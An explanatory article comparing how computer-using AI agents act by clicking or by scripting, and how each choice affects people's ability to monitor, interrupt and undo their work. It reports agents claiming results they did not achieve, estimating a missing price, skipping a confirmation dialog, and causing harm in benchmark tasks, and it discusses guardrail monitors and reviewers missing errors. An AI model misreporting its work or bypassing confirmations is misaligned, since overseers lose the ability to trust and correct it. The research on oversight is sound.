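# Clicking or scripting: how a computer-using agent's choice of action affects human oversight

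## How agents click and how they script

A computer-using agent is an AI model that operates a computer to carry out a task, such as filling in a web form, tidying a folder or changing a setting. It can work as most people do, through the windows, menus and buttons of a graphical user interface (GUI). Each click, keystroke, drag or scroll is one GUI action. The agent can also write a script, which is code that the computer runs, from a one-line command to a long program. Scripts often run through a shell, or command line, a text interface that gives access to files, programs and the network. An agent that can use both the GUI and scripts within the same task is a hybrid agent.

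Clicking and scripting can produce the same result, but they give the people responsible for the agent different things to check and different amounts of time to check them. A person can easily follow a cursor as it moves slowly from button to button, although each click is only a pair of screen coordinates. A script spells out what the computer will do, but it can finish running before anyone has read it. Whether scripting makes agents harder to oversee than clicking depends largely on how each method works.

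### The loop between model and computer

On its own, a model only produces text, so other software has to turn that text into mouse movements or running programs. Google's developer guide breaks this process into four steps. An application sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model returns a proposed action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The application carries out the action. It then sends back a new screenshot, and the model proposes the next action. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* uses the same cycle, which the company calls the agent loop. The loop ends when the model stops requesting actions or when the application reaches a limit on the number of rounds, which is ten by default in Anthropic's sample code.

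The harness is the software that shows the model the computer's state, carries out the model's actions and enforces limits. Its details can greatly affect how well a model performs. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the same models the same 55 desktop tasks and changed only the format in which the models had to express their actions. Qwen3.8 Flash Next's average score fell from 81.64 to 28.90 out of 100, while another model's rose by more than 50 points. One run failed before the first click because the model wrote a coordinate as `[780]` and the harness accepted only `780`.

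The loop is useful for oversight because the model proposes each action before it is executed, so the harness can refuse the action or ask a person first. OpenAI warns developers that the status "completed" on a call means only that the model has finished writing it, and the application still has to execute it. Google's newer models help the harness decide by attaching a short statement of intent to each action ("Click the search box to type the destination"), and a separate safety system may mark the action as allowed, blocked or in need of the user's confirmation.

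An agent gets different feedback from clicking than from scripting. In the hybrid agent of *CUA-Master* (2026), a GUI action returns a screenshot, while a shell command returns its printed output, any error messages and a status. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) treats the two as one control loop with different feedback, in which a screenshot is richer but a shell command's exit code, a number that signals success or failure, is less ambiguous. However, an exit code can't show whether the command was the right one, so a script that archives the wrong folder without an error still reports success. Anthropic also cautions that its Claude models sometimes proceed as if an action had worked without checking, and suggests instructing them to take and evaluate a screenshot after each step.

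### Structured actions, GUI-driving scripts and direct scripts

Suppose an office asks an agent to archive 240 old invoices from a shared folder and email the owner of each. The office's document program lists these invoices beside two buttons, "Notify owner" and "Archive", and removes each one from the list once it is archived.

With structured GUI actions, the model names each action and its arguments in a fixed format, and the harness performs them:

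```
click(x=212, y=160)    # first invoice in the list
click(x=905, y=131)    # "Notify owner"
click(x=905, y=88)     # "Archive"
```

Anthropic's tool offers 17 such operations, including clicking, typing, scrolling and taking a screenshot. The harness can distinguish a click from a keystroke without analyzing any program, but a click's coordinates are hard to interpret without the screenshot they refer to.

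A GUI-driving script is a program that works the mouse, keyboard or browser itself. It usually relies on a ready-made library such as PyAutoGUI, for desktops, or Playwright, for web browsers:

```
for i in range(240):
    click(212, 160); click(905, 131); click(905, 88)
```

Someone watching the screen would see much the same thing as before, but the model has made only one decision, and 720 clicks follow from it. If a dialog box covers the buttons at the twelfth invoice, this loop keeps clicking in the same places because it doesn't check the screen.

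A direct script bypasses the screen and changes files, databases or online services:

```
for invoice in old_invoices("/shared/invoices"):
    move(invoice, "/shared/archive")
    send_email(invoice.owner, "Archived: " + invoice.name)
```

PyAutoGUI's developers illustrate the contrast with a sample script that drags the brush around Microsoft Paint to draw a square spiral. Another script could generate the image file without opening Paint, but it couldn't use Paint's brushes. *HybridCUA* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which an agent switched from clicking to scripting while trying to raise the maximum volume of the media player VLC from 125 to 200 percent. The agent spent six steps in the player's preference menus without success, then found the configuration file and changed the number with a one-line command. The new limit never appeared on screen during the run, and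 the evidence of the change was a line of text that the command printed.

People confuse these ways of acting partly because the same library can be used in different ways. In Google's sample code, the model returns a structured click, and the harness performs it through Playwright. A developer wrote that harness code in advance and had time to review it. With OpenAI's code-execution option, which the company recommends for GPT-6 Astra, the model itself writes the Playwright or PyAutoGUI program during the task.

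Tool names also do not reliably show whether an agent is clicking or scripting. Chen and colleagues built their agent to perform every operation on the computer through a single tool, `bash`, named after a common shell. A click at position (906, 287) reaches that tool as a few lines of PyAutoGUI code, and the edit to VLC's configuration file reaches it as a shell command. A log that recorded only the tool's name would not distinguish the two. An agent limited to GUI actions can also run a shell command by opening a terminal window, typing `mkdir -p /tmp/proj` and pressing Enter. Chen and colleagues found such sequences in their click-by-click recordings and converted them into direct commands. Removing an agent's shell tool therefore does not remove its access to the shell if it can still use a terminal window through the GUI.

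A GUI-driving script is even harder to distinguish from a direct script, since both are programs. One of the interfaces that Zhao and colleagues tested accepts PyAutoGUI code of up to 20,000 characters. The harness checks the code for syntax errors and correctly formed scroll commands, but it has no list of permitted functions. A program meant for clicking could therefore also delete a file, unless the surrounding environment prevents it. Researchers who want to keep the two routes separate need rules to do so. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), for example, bars code execution, shell commands and direct edits to files or databases in its GUI condition. Some designers don't want to separate them. In *CUAWright* (2026), the terminal command is the model's only primary action, and the agent uses the GUI through its code as a fallback.

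### Several actions in one call

An observation point is a moment when the agent or its overseer sees the result so far before anything more happens. A batch is a set of changes made between two such points. Both scripts and structured actions readily produce batches. A single call to OpenAI's structured tool can click a search field and type a word into it, with a new screenshot only after both. Anthropic's models can likewise return several clicks and keystrokes in one response, and a single key-press action can have a repeat count of up to 100. The harness should run the actions in a response in order and, if one fails, skip the rest and report them as not executed. Because one response can complete a multistep operation, Anthropic also advises developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to put that check before each action. Developers can turn off multi-action responses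 and receive one action at a time.

In *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, Alibaba's MAI-UI Team (2026) analysed its hybrid agent on two versions of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. About 40 percent of the agent's actions came in batches, which averaged 3.1 actions each. Most batches contained only GUI actions (75.8 percent on one version and 64.7 percent on the other), while 13.1 and 15.0 percent contained only shell commands. In one case the agent filled in a form with a sequence of 21 actions and stopped at the next dialog box whose content it could not predict.

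Unlike a script, a structured batch still has one entry per action, so the harness can count the actions beforehand and pause between any two of them. A script's length doesn't show how many actions it will perform, since the loop above would be as long for 240 invoices as for 24,000.

However, agents that write scripts do not always put the whole task into one script. OpenAI's sample instructions tell the model to check the screen after a short group of actions, even when it acts through code. Zhao and colleagues measured the number of model responses per task. GPT-6 Astra averaged 8.8 when it wrote PyAutoGUI programs, compared with 10.3 and 10.5 with two structured interfaces. An older model, Kimi K2.6, averaged 36.1 with programs and 12.5 and 23.1 with structured actions. These averages are a poor measure of efficiency because they include failed runs, some of which ended early, but they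 do show that an agent can write code and still return for a new observation many times.

### Monitoring, interrupting and undoing

Human oversight of an agent involves three tasks. Monitoring means following what the agent is doing or is about to do closely enough to notice a mistake. Interrupting means stopping the agent before the rest of its effects occur. Undoing means restoring the state before an action or, if that is impossible, offsetting the harm, for example with a refund or a correction.

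All three have counterparts in European law. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight as of July 2026, requires that the people in charge of a system be able to monitor its operation, interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure, and override or reverse its output. The rule covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It also requires the system to halt "in a safe state". If someone stops the direct script between its second and third lines, one invoice is in the archive but its owner has received no email.

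A person can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. They may see what is going wrong but have no way to stop it, or they may stop the run promptly, but only after the agent has sent a hundred emails. They can move files back to their folder and may be able to recover a deleted file from the recycle bin, but they cannot take back a sent email.

When a faulty script controls the mouse, the user may find it hard to click on the window that would close the program. The PyAutoGUI library therefore pauses for a tenth of a second after each of its functions, and if the user pushes the cursor into a corner of the screen, the next function call raises an error instead of continuing. The programming manual Automate the Boring Stuff notes that instructions from outside the library do not get this pause. A line that moves a file or sends an email runs at full speed, even in a script that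 otherwise clicks.

### The invoices in numbers

The figures here for the invoice task are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. An agent that clicks needs three actions and six seconds per invoice, so the whole job takes 720 actions and 24 minutes. An agent that uses a direct script needs one call, which takes half a second to move the files and hand the messages to a mail server.

| Way of acting | Calls by the model | Time | Effects |
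|---|---|---|---|
| Structured actions, one per call | 720 | 24 minutes | 240 moves, 240 emails |
| Structured actions, three per call | 240 | 24 minutes | 240 moves, 240 emails |
| GUI-driving script | 1 | at least 72 seconds | 240 moves, 240 emails |
| Direct script | 1 | half a second | 240 moves, 240 emails |

The 72 seconds include only PyAutoGUI's default pauses, a tenth of a second for each of 720 clicks. The document program would also need time to respond. The agent receives no new observation during that minute or more, but a person at the screen can watch the cursor and stop the script by moving the mouse to a corner of the screen.

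Six seconds per invoice is fast compared with slightly older agents. *SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) timed five screenshot-based agents on tasks in the business software Salesforce. Three of the agents averaged 10 to 14 seconds a step and the other two around 40, calculated by dividing minutes per task by steps per task. At 11 seconds a step, the 720 clicks would take about two and a quarter hours one at a time, or 44 minutes in groups of three. Faster models will have narrowed this gap, but an agent that waits for a screenshot after every invoice is still much slower than half a second per invoice.

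A single GUI action can also have many effects. In an ordinary file manager, an agent can select all 240 invoices with a keyboard shortcut and drag them into the archive folder. A script would move the same files, and either move could be reversed. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* describes command-line actions as "far more consequential and irreversible" than GUI actions, which is only partly true here. The emails can't be recalled whether the agent clicks or scripts, but clicking takes six seconds per invoice, so someone might still stop the run after the first few.

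## When and why agents choose scripts

An office that gives its invoices to an agent may have no say in whether the agent processes them by clicking, which takes 24 minutes, or by scripting, which takes half a second. The developer may have built the agent to use only one method, or to prefer one over the other. In other systems, a planning model chooses the method for each part of the job, or the agent follows a habit from its training. Developers and researchers who prefer scripts mostly cite speed and success rates, and seldom mention oversight.

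### Who makes the choice

The choice of harness can determine, before an agent sees a task, whether it clicks or writes scripts. OpenAI recommends code execution for GPT-6 Astra, and developers who follow this advice get an agent that writes scripts to operate the GUI, although structured actions are also available. The company advises them to run the scripts in an isolated browser or virtual machine (a simulated computer), to limit the steps, time or cost of a run, and to provide a way to cancel it.

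Other products give the agent several ways to act and rank them. According to Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), Claude tries the most precise tool first. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, tries connectors first, then the browser, then the screen. A connector is a ready-made link to a service such as Gmail or Slack, which the agent uses by filling in a request rather than writing a program. Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, also has a shell, which it tries after connectors and before the browser, with the screen again last. Anthropic says that working through the screen is slower than using a direct integration and that Claude is less practised at it than at writing code. Claude must also ask permission before it uses a new application. OpenAI's *Computer Use* similarly advises using the screen with the coding agent Codex when command-line tools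 and integrations aren't enough, for example to reproduce a bug that appears only in the GUI.

In a system with several models, one model can choose between clicking and scripting for the others. *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among three. An orchestrator plans the task and delegates parts of it but never operates the computer itself. A programmer writes and runs Python or shell scripts, reads their output and revises them, for up to 20 rounds. A GUI operator clicks and types, for up to 25 steps. The orchestrator's choice is limited because it is instructed to try the programmer first for any file operation.

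The orchestrator sees little of how either helper worked. After a script, it receives a text summary and no screenshot, so its instructions are to have the GUI operator reopen the changed file. After a series of clicks, it receives a summary and the final screenshot. Song and colleagues describe how a GUI operator could mistype a value in a spreadsheet and then scroll down, leaving the error outside the only screenshot the orchestrator receives.

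Their tests on OSWorld show why developers want both helpers. The programmer alone completed 35.7 percent of the tasks, with an average of 1.14 steps per success. The GUI operator alone completed 50.7 percent, with an average of 11.2 steps, and the full system completed 60.8 percent, with an average of 10.15. Adding the programmer removed only about one step in ten, so most of the full system's work was evidently still clicking. The models are now old, but the researchers' explanation for the gain still applies. Tasks that took more actions failed more often, and a single wrong click can derail a long sequence. An agent that placed 99.9 percent of its clicks correctly and never noticed its mistakes would complete all 720 clicks of the invoice job without an error only about 49 percent of the time. A script avoids this accumulated risk, but an error in its loop affects all 240 invoices.

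A single model can also switch between clicking and scripting during a task. *OpenGCUA* (2026) compares systems by how often they make this choice. An orchestrator chooses once per subtask, while Alibaba's Qwen-UI-Agent chooses at every action. Qwen-UI-Agent divides its actions almost evenly between the GUI and the shell, according to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*. In *OpenGCUA*'s own design, each step is a program that can use every interface, so one script may contain both clicks and shell commands. Models may also prefer one method regardless of how often they can choose. *CUAWright* cites 2026 research in which recent frontier models increasingly favored programmatic actions, even in harnesses built for GUI use.

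### How training creates a preference

Agents that have a shell do not necessarily use it well. When Chen and colleagues gave a shell to four existing agents, all four did worse on OSWorld, by 2.5 to 11.5 percentage points. One of the four, EvoCUA-32B, used the shell for only 0.15 percent of its steps. The score of Qwen3.5-9B, the small model the researchers planned to train, fell from 38.8 to 18.4 percent. It took fewer steps only because it failed sooner.

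The researchers first trained the model to imitate about 5,000 recordings of successful attempts, which used clicks only, shell commands only or both. They then prepared 3,000 practice tasks with automatic checks of the result. To find out where the shell helped, they had a stronger model attempt each task 16 times each with clicks only, with the shell only and with both. They chose the method with the highest success rate, or the one with fewer steps if the rates were within five points of each other. They then labeled each task by whether using the shell was an advantage.

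In the second stage, the model practised on 1,000 of these tasks and received a reward for each attempt:

```
reward = success + 0.1 × (success and shell use matches the label)
```

"Success" is 1 if the final state passes the check and 0 otherwise. An attempt counts as using the shell if it contains at least one direct command. Each failed shell command adds a separate penalty with a weight of 0.3.

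The training method can magnify the small bonus of 0.1. It takes eight attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If all eight attempts at the invoice job succeed, four with a shell command and four without, and the label favors the shell, the attempts with a command earn 1.1 and the others earn 1.0. The average is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the attempts with a command score +1 and the others −1, as wide a gap as if half of the attempts had failed. Once the model can do a task either way, its choice of interface can account for the whole difference in reward, apart from command errors.

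| Qwen3.5-9B | Interfaces | Accuracy on OSWorld | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | GUI | 38.8% | 31.6 |
| Before training | GUI and shell | 18.4% | 22.1 |
| After training | GUI | 50.4% | 22.1 |
| After training | GUI and shell | 53.6% | 14.0 |

The trained hybrid agent, HybridCUA-9B, used the shell for 64 percent of its steps. It was 3.2 points more accurate than a version that had the same amount of practice but only the GUI, a difference of about 12 of 361 tasks in a single run. The larger gain was in the number of steps, which fell by over a third. The interface bonus explains only part of the agent's shell use, since without the bonus it still used the shell for 58.9 percent of its steps. It was also about as accurate without the bonus, but it shortened its runs less.

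These rewards cover success, the choice of interface and command errors, but not whether a person can review or reverse the work. An agent that copies the invoices to a backup folder before moving them earns no more than one that doesn't, and it risks a penalty if the extra command fails. The agent also couldn't learn from lasting damage, because the researchers reset its virtual machine after every attempt. Some caution can still arise because it helps the agent succeed. HybridCUA-9B often read a file back after changing it, and it used the shell for 98.4 percent of these checks. The stronger model that produced the shell recordings was also told that `rm -rf`, which deletes whole folders, is irreversible and that it should double-check the path. The trained agent saw only the recordings, not these instructions. Chen and colleagues write that shell access "amplifies what an agent can do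 in a single action" and that real use would require further safeguards and human oversight.

Their results also give developers a reason to send clicks and commands through the same tool. After imitation training on the same recordings, an agent with one tool for everything reached 46.0 percent accuracy, compared with 38.8 percent for an agent with separate GUI and shell tools. But when an agent uses one tool for everything, a reviewer can't tell clicks from commands in a log of tool names.

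### The same 440 tasks by screen and by command

Most comparisons of clicking and scripting use different tasks for each. *GUI vs. CLI*, published in June 2026, tested both on the same 440 tasks, with the same wording, starting states and automatic checks. The tasks covered 18 applications, including the image editor GIMP, the audio editor Audacity and the browser Chrome. GUI agents could use only the screen. Command-line agents had to work through "skills", ready-made commands for each application, and could not write a script that edited the output file directly. The experiment therefore tests command-line work with less freedom than an ordinary shell gives.

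| Agent | Route | Tasks passed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GUI | 59.1% | 456 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GUI | 55.9% | 346 s |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | Original skills | 48.2% | 188 s |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | Original skills | 24.3% | 249 s |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | Repaired skills | 69.3% | 163 s |

The best GUI agent beat the best command-line agent by 11 points but took more than twice as long. Opus 4.7 passed more than twice as many tasks by clicking as it did through the skills. Much of this gap arose because the original skills could satisfy only 37.6 percent of the conditions that the automatic checks tested. After the researchers had Codex repair the skills, the agent's success rate rose to 69.3 percent. That is an upper bound, because Codex could see the checks while making the repairs and new tasks would expose other gaps. With the repaired skills, the agent still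 passed only 35.3 percent of the web tasks, the same as before, compared with 88.2 percent for GPT-5.4 using the GUI. It did slightly worse than before on documents and spreadsheets.

Command-line and GUI agents failed for different reasons. The researchers examined 80 failed runs from the best agent of each type. Of the command-line runs, 75 failed mainly because a skill was missing or did not work as documented. Of the GUI runs, 49 failed because the agent made a mistake in a procedure, for instance by skipping a confirmation or stopping too early, and 31 because it couldn't find the right control. GUI agents ran out of steps while drawing a four-page diagram that the command-line agents built from named pages, shapes and connectors. In Audacity, the GUI agents added four chapter labels through the menus, while the command-line agents had no reliable command for creating them.

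On 176 tasks, the researchers told a GUI agent running GPT-5.4 which menus to open and what to confirm. Its average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but its success rate rose only from 59.7 to 60.2 percent. Better commands made a large difference to scripting, so the balance between clicking and scripting will depend partly on what software makers provide. *CLI-Anything* (2026), the project behind the skills, argues that applications should offer commands that agents can inspect and replay, with the GUI kept for people and as a fallback. Such commands could also be easier to oversee than free-form scripts, because each has a name and a documented purpose.

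### Coding agents on desktops and phones

Coding agents with an ordinary shell have more freedom than the skills allowed. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) tested Codex and Claude Code inside the desktops of OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, without any special means of controlling the GUI. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 54.0 percent and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 49.9 percent. An audit of the results raised these scores to 71.8 and 68.5 percent. The same two models had reported scores of 78.7 and 78.0 percent when working from screenshots. The coding agents therefore scored 25 to 28 points lower before the audit and 7 to 10 points lower after it, but the second comparison is uneven because the GUI scores had no matching audit. Without a GUI controller, the agents still completed about half or more of a benchmark designed for clicking.

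Phones offer a similar choice. Android has a command-line shell that developers can reach from a connected computer. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, compared coding agents that used only this shell with agents that tapped and swiped. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 71.8 percent of the tasks in the AndroidWorld benchmark, and the best GUI agent that the researchers ran themselves completed 69.3 percent. On the harder MobileWorld benchmark, the figures were 51.9 and 43.2 percent. However, the GUI agents used open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while the leading coding agents used frontier commercial models. The results therefore show that agents can complete phone tasks through the shell, but not how much of the coding agents' lead comes from using it.

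How many steps scripting saved also depended on the task. On AndroidWorld, Claude Code averaged 15.2 steps and the best GUI agent 15.5. The gap was wider on 45 types of task that the researchers designed to suit the shell, such as deleting every installation file in a folder or finding the three largest categories of spending. On these, the coding agents averaged 10.7 steps and had success rates of 61 to 69 percent, while the GUI agents averaged 18.6 steps and had success rates of 22 to 33 percent. The coding agents' instructions encouraged short runs by recommending that they batch commands and limit exploration.

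A shorter run can skip a confirmation step, as one pair of recordings shows. To delete a video, the GUI agent took seven steps, which included opening the file manager, finding the right folder, searching for the file and confirming the deletion. The coding agent listed the folder, deleted the file and listed the folder again to check the result, without triggering the phone's confirmation dialog. The dialog offered little protection in the GUI run either, because the agent answered it without a person.

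Small differences in accuracy between clicking and scripting also need caution because a change of action format can have a much larger effect. Zhao and colleagues tested eight models with 126 harness configurations, all of which operated the GUI. In their first comparison, changing the action format lowered Qwen3.8 Flash Next's score by more than 50 points. Across 18 matched pairs of configurations, the same change lowered its score by an average of 34 points and raised Kimi K3's by 39. HybridCUA-9B's advantage over its GUI-only counterpart was only 3.2 points. An unfamiliar action format may also explain some of the drop in performance that Chen and colleagues saw when they gave untrained agents a shell. Stronger models can be less sensitive to the choice of configuration. The middle 80 percent of configurations scored between 84 and 94 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 33 to 91 with Kimi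 K3. A developer whose model is less sensitive can therefore choose between clicks and scripts for other reasons, including ease of oversight, with less concern about losing accuracy.

### Where clicking remains necessary

Some tasks have no useful command. Gu and colleagues worked with language models to find a shell solution for every task in their two phone benchmarks, and had three outside professionals review the results. The search found no solution for 13 of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld and 16 of the 117 in MobileWorld. Those tasks included copying out receipts from photographs, drawing freehand, taking pictures and reading shopping-cart totals that no public interface provides. On the desktop, an agent needs the screen for applications without usable commands and for tasks that check what a user would see, such as testing a button.

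Even an agent trained to use the shell still uses the GUI for visual work. HybridCUA-9B used clicks for 74 percent of its steps in Chrome and for 58 percent of the steps in which it adjusted positions or layout. It used the shell for 84 percent of its steps in operating-system tasks. Many runs combine clicks and shell commands. In a training example from Chen and colleagues, an agent installed a code editor extension with a command, clicked through the theme picker to preview and select a color theme, and then read the settings file to confirm that the editor had saved the choice.

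The share of an agent's steps that use the shell is a poor measure of risk, because many shell commands only read data. In the phone study, the shell's lead over tapping was widest, about 52 points, on questions that require adding up or ranking many records. A mistake on these questions produces a wrong answer but doesn't change the data. The lead was narrowest, about 30 points, on bulk changes, because an agent that taps can repeat the same operation until it finishes. A 30-point lead is still a strong reason to script bulk changes, and one wrong condition in a bulk change can affect every item.

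For the invoice job, the agent's choice would depend on how the office stores its documents and sends its mail. If the invoices are ordinary files and the mail server accepts messages from scripts, an agent that prefers the shell will probably write the direct script. If the document program keeps the invoices in a private format and can notify owners only through a button in its window, the agent has to use the GUI, but it can still write a script that clicks in a loop.

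## What a reviewer can read from clicks and from scripts

The agent's method determines what someone in the office can look at when checking the invoice job. An agent that clicks one action at a time leaves 720 screen positions, each with a screenshot. An agent that uses the direct script leaves three lines of code, perhaps some printed output, and a folder whose contents have changed. The reviewer can read the code before it runs, but most of the screenshots don't exist until the job is well under way.

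### Evidence before and after the action

A reviewer may have the agent's own explanation and an operating-system log, as well as screenshots, code and printed output. The log can record system calls, which are the requests any program makes to open a file, start another program or connect to the network.

| Evidence | Before the action | Only afterwards | Lay user | Expert | Automated monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
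| Screenshot and click position | Current screen and target | Resulting screen | Can follow each step | Can also recognize a risky setting | Needs a model that interprets images |
| Agent's stated reasoning | Intention, if the agent gives one | Account of what it did | Easy to read, hard to verify | Can compare it with other records | Can process it, but needs a second source |
| Script text | Every written instruction | Nothing new | Often unreadable | Can read, test and compare it | Can search it for known commands |
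| Command output | Nothing | Results, errors, exit code | Partly readable | Can trace an error to its cause | Can detect reported failures |
| Operating-system log | Nothing, unless the script has a trial run | Files, programs and connections used | Unreadable without a summary | Can reconstruct many effects | Can filter it and raise alerts |

An agent writes both its scripts and its stated reasoning, but the computer runs a script exactly as written. The agent's clicks may not match the intention it stated.

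An automated monitor with enough context can check a click before it happens. In the benchmark *OSGuard* (2026), a guardrail model receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, then allows the action or blocks it as unrelated to the task or unsafe. A click on "Archive" would probably pass this check for the first invoice and again for the 240th. Each decision covers one invoice, whereas a monitor that reads the direct script has to judge the whole job at once.

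### Reading a script before it runs

An expert can read the direct script before it runs and see that each invoice moves before its owner gets an email, that the three lines contain no delete command, and that the loop covers whatever `old_invoices` returns. They can also compare the script with last month's version line by line, or try it on a copy of the folder with the email line removed. The expert can't review clicks this way in advance if the agent chooses them one at a time, because it hasn't chosen its 300th click when the expert sees the first.

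Program text is also easy to search in bulk. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Of the agents' 355,942 actions, 1,148 (0.3 percent) matched a search pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. A reviewer with limited time could start with those. Click records offer much less to search. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich considered using GUI-Odyssey, a dataset of GUI tasks, but found that it stored each step as an action type and screen coordinates, with no text from the agent.

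However, a search finds only what the text contains. The direct script doesn't contain the cut-off date for an "old" invoice or any email addresses, because the computer works these out when the script runs. If someone has changed the cut-off in `old_invoices` from two years to two months, the three lines look the same, but the script archives far more invoices.

A reviewer can tell even less from a command that starts another program. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which tells a build tool to delete old build files and create new ones. In one folder the command deletes only files that the tool can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history, because a separate file in each folder, the Makefile, defines what "clean" does.

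A cautious reviewer can prevent most of the damage from an opaque command, but it also stops a lot of legitimate work. The researchers built 102 tasks in which a harmless request led an agent to run a program that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless program. With no reviewer, 71.6 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. An AI reviewer that read the command and the full conversation reduced this to 17.6 percent, but it also blocked the command in 61.8 percent of the safe twins. When the reviewer could read the files that the command referred to and predict the effects, harm fell to 3.9 percent, but it still blocked 61.8 percent of the safe twins.

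### How often people find errors in an agent's code

Reviewers miss many errors even when they can see all the relevant code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the checks supplied with the task. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, and they could read, run and edit the code. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent.

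Programming skill made a large difference. Beginners fixed 16.7 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the figures for those two groups are rough. Frequent use of AI agents was not associated with better results. Even the beginners could read and write simple scripts, which many office workers can't do. An ordinary user who has to approve the invoice script may therefore be less able to find its defects than any group in the study.

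Reviewers also usually didn't realize when they had failed. In 34 of 43 unresolved cases (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing during successful tasks, which is consistent with stopping to read or think.

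When the checks failed visibly, participants readily recognized that the code was faulty. This helps a reviewer when a script crashes, but not when it archives the wrong invoices and exits normally. Seeing a failure also seemed to help participants catch later silent defects, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small and come from a laboratory study of single functions. A reviewer of live commands might be more careful or more rushed.

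### Watching an agent click

Clicks take less expertise to review than scripts, since anyone who uses the document program can follow what the agent is doing. But a correct click on the first invoice doesn't show whether the agent will choose the right invoices later, or that it plans to email 240 people.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how well people supervise an agent on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as pre-checked consent boxes. Each of 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, an earlier OpenAI browser agent, performing eight others. They could pause a recording, or skip it to reject what the agent was doing.

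Supervised runs avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone for 10 of the 16 dark patterns. The rates were equal for four patterns and lower in supervised runs for two. The paper reports 14 improvements, apparently by including the four ties, all at 100 percent. Avoidance rose from 33.3 to 80.0 percent for harmful default settings but fell from 40.0 to 25.0 percent for forced registration. Some of the gain came from participants who did not identify the manipulation but ended the task because the agent had done something unexpected.

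The participants noticed less of what was on the page when supervising the agent than when working alone. They reported seeing no manipulation in 66 percent of supervised tasks, compared with 59 percent of unsupervised ones. Several looked only at the product the agent selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent made a choice. Someone supervising the invoice job could likewise follow every click on "Archive" and overlook an old invoice that the agent skipped.

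Reviewing a run afterwards is no easier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, which shows a browser agent's plan, a text description of each action and screenshots. In the first study, one participant believed a log entry that said the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the browser showed that it had added only two. In another task, comparing ticket prices, the agent couldn't find the child's price in six runs, so it estimated one. Only three of the six participants noticed.

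The second study tested three ways of summarizing a finished run. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct, and they could consult the full record.

| Summary of the run | Wrong answers that participants judged correctly | Average time on these answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 427 s |
| Text with links to screenshots | 52% | 294 s |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 542 s |

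The displays covered different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. But the participants' comments also suggest a problem with the flowchart. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a diagram of the process made this more likely. The checklist instead directed their attention to whether the result met the user's requirements.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the ordinary display with a new one that linked a checklist to the detailed record. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was 77.1 percent, compared with 72.9 percent, a difference too small to be meaningful with 12 people. When participants wrongly accepted an answer, however, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of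 7 compared with 3.6.

These results don't show whether people find more errors in code or in click records, because the studies used different tasks, errors and participants, and none gave reviewers the same job done both ways. The length of click records is itself a disadvantage. At five seconds per screenshot, a reviewer would need an hour to review the 720 clicks, more than twice as long as the agent took to make them.

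A reviewer would probably check a sample, which catches some kinds of error more reliably than others. If the agent misclicked on just one invoice, a random sample of 20 would have about an 8 percent chance of including it. Any single email would reveal the mistake if a script sent every owner the wrong message. But a small sample could also miss a rare scripting error. For example, a script might mishandle only file names that contain an apostrophe.

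### When subtasks hide the purpose

A series of reasonable steps can have a harmful result. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, April 2026) introduced OS-BLIND, which tests whether agents notice when this happens. The instructions for all 300 tasks are harmless, but the harm comes from what the agent finds on the computer or from the result of its work. For example, a user might ask the agent to forward a document that turns out to contain passwords. An attack counts as successful if the agent causes the specified harm in at least one of three runs.

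Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an attack success rate of 73.0 percent when it worked alone and 92.7 percent when it did the clicking in CoAct-1, the system in which an orchestrator, here GPT-5, divides work among helpers. When a second copy of Claude replaced GPT-5, the rate was still about 91 percent, a figure calculated from the results for the two halves of the benchmark.

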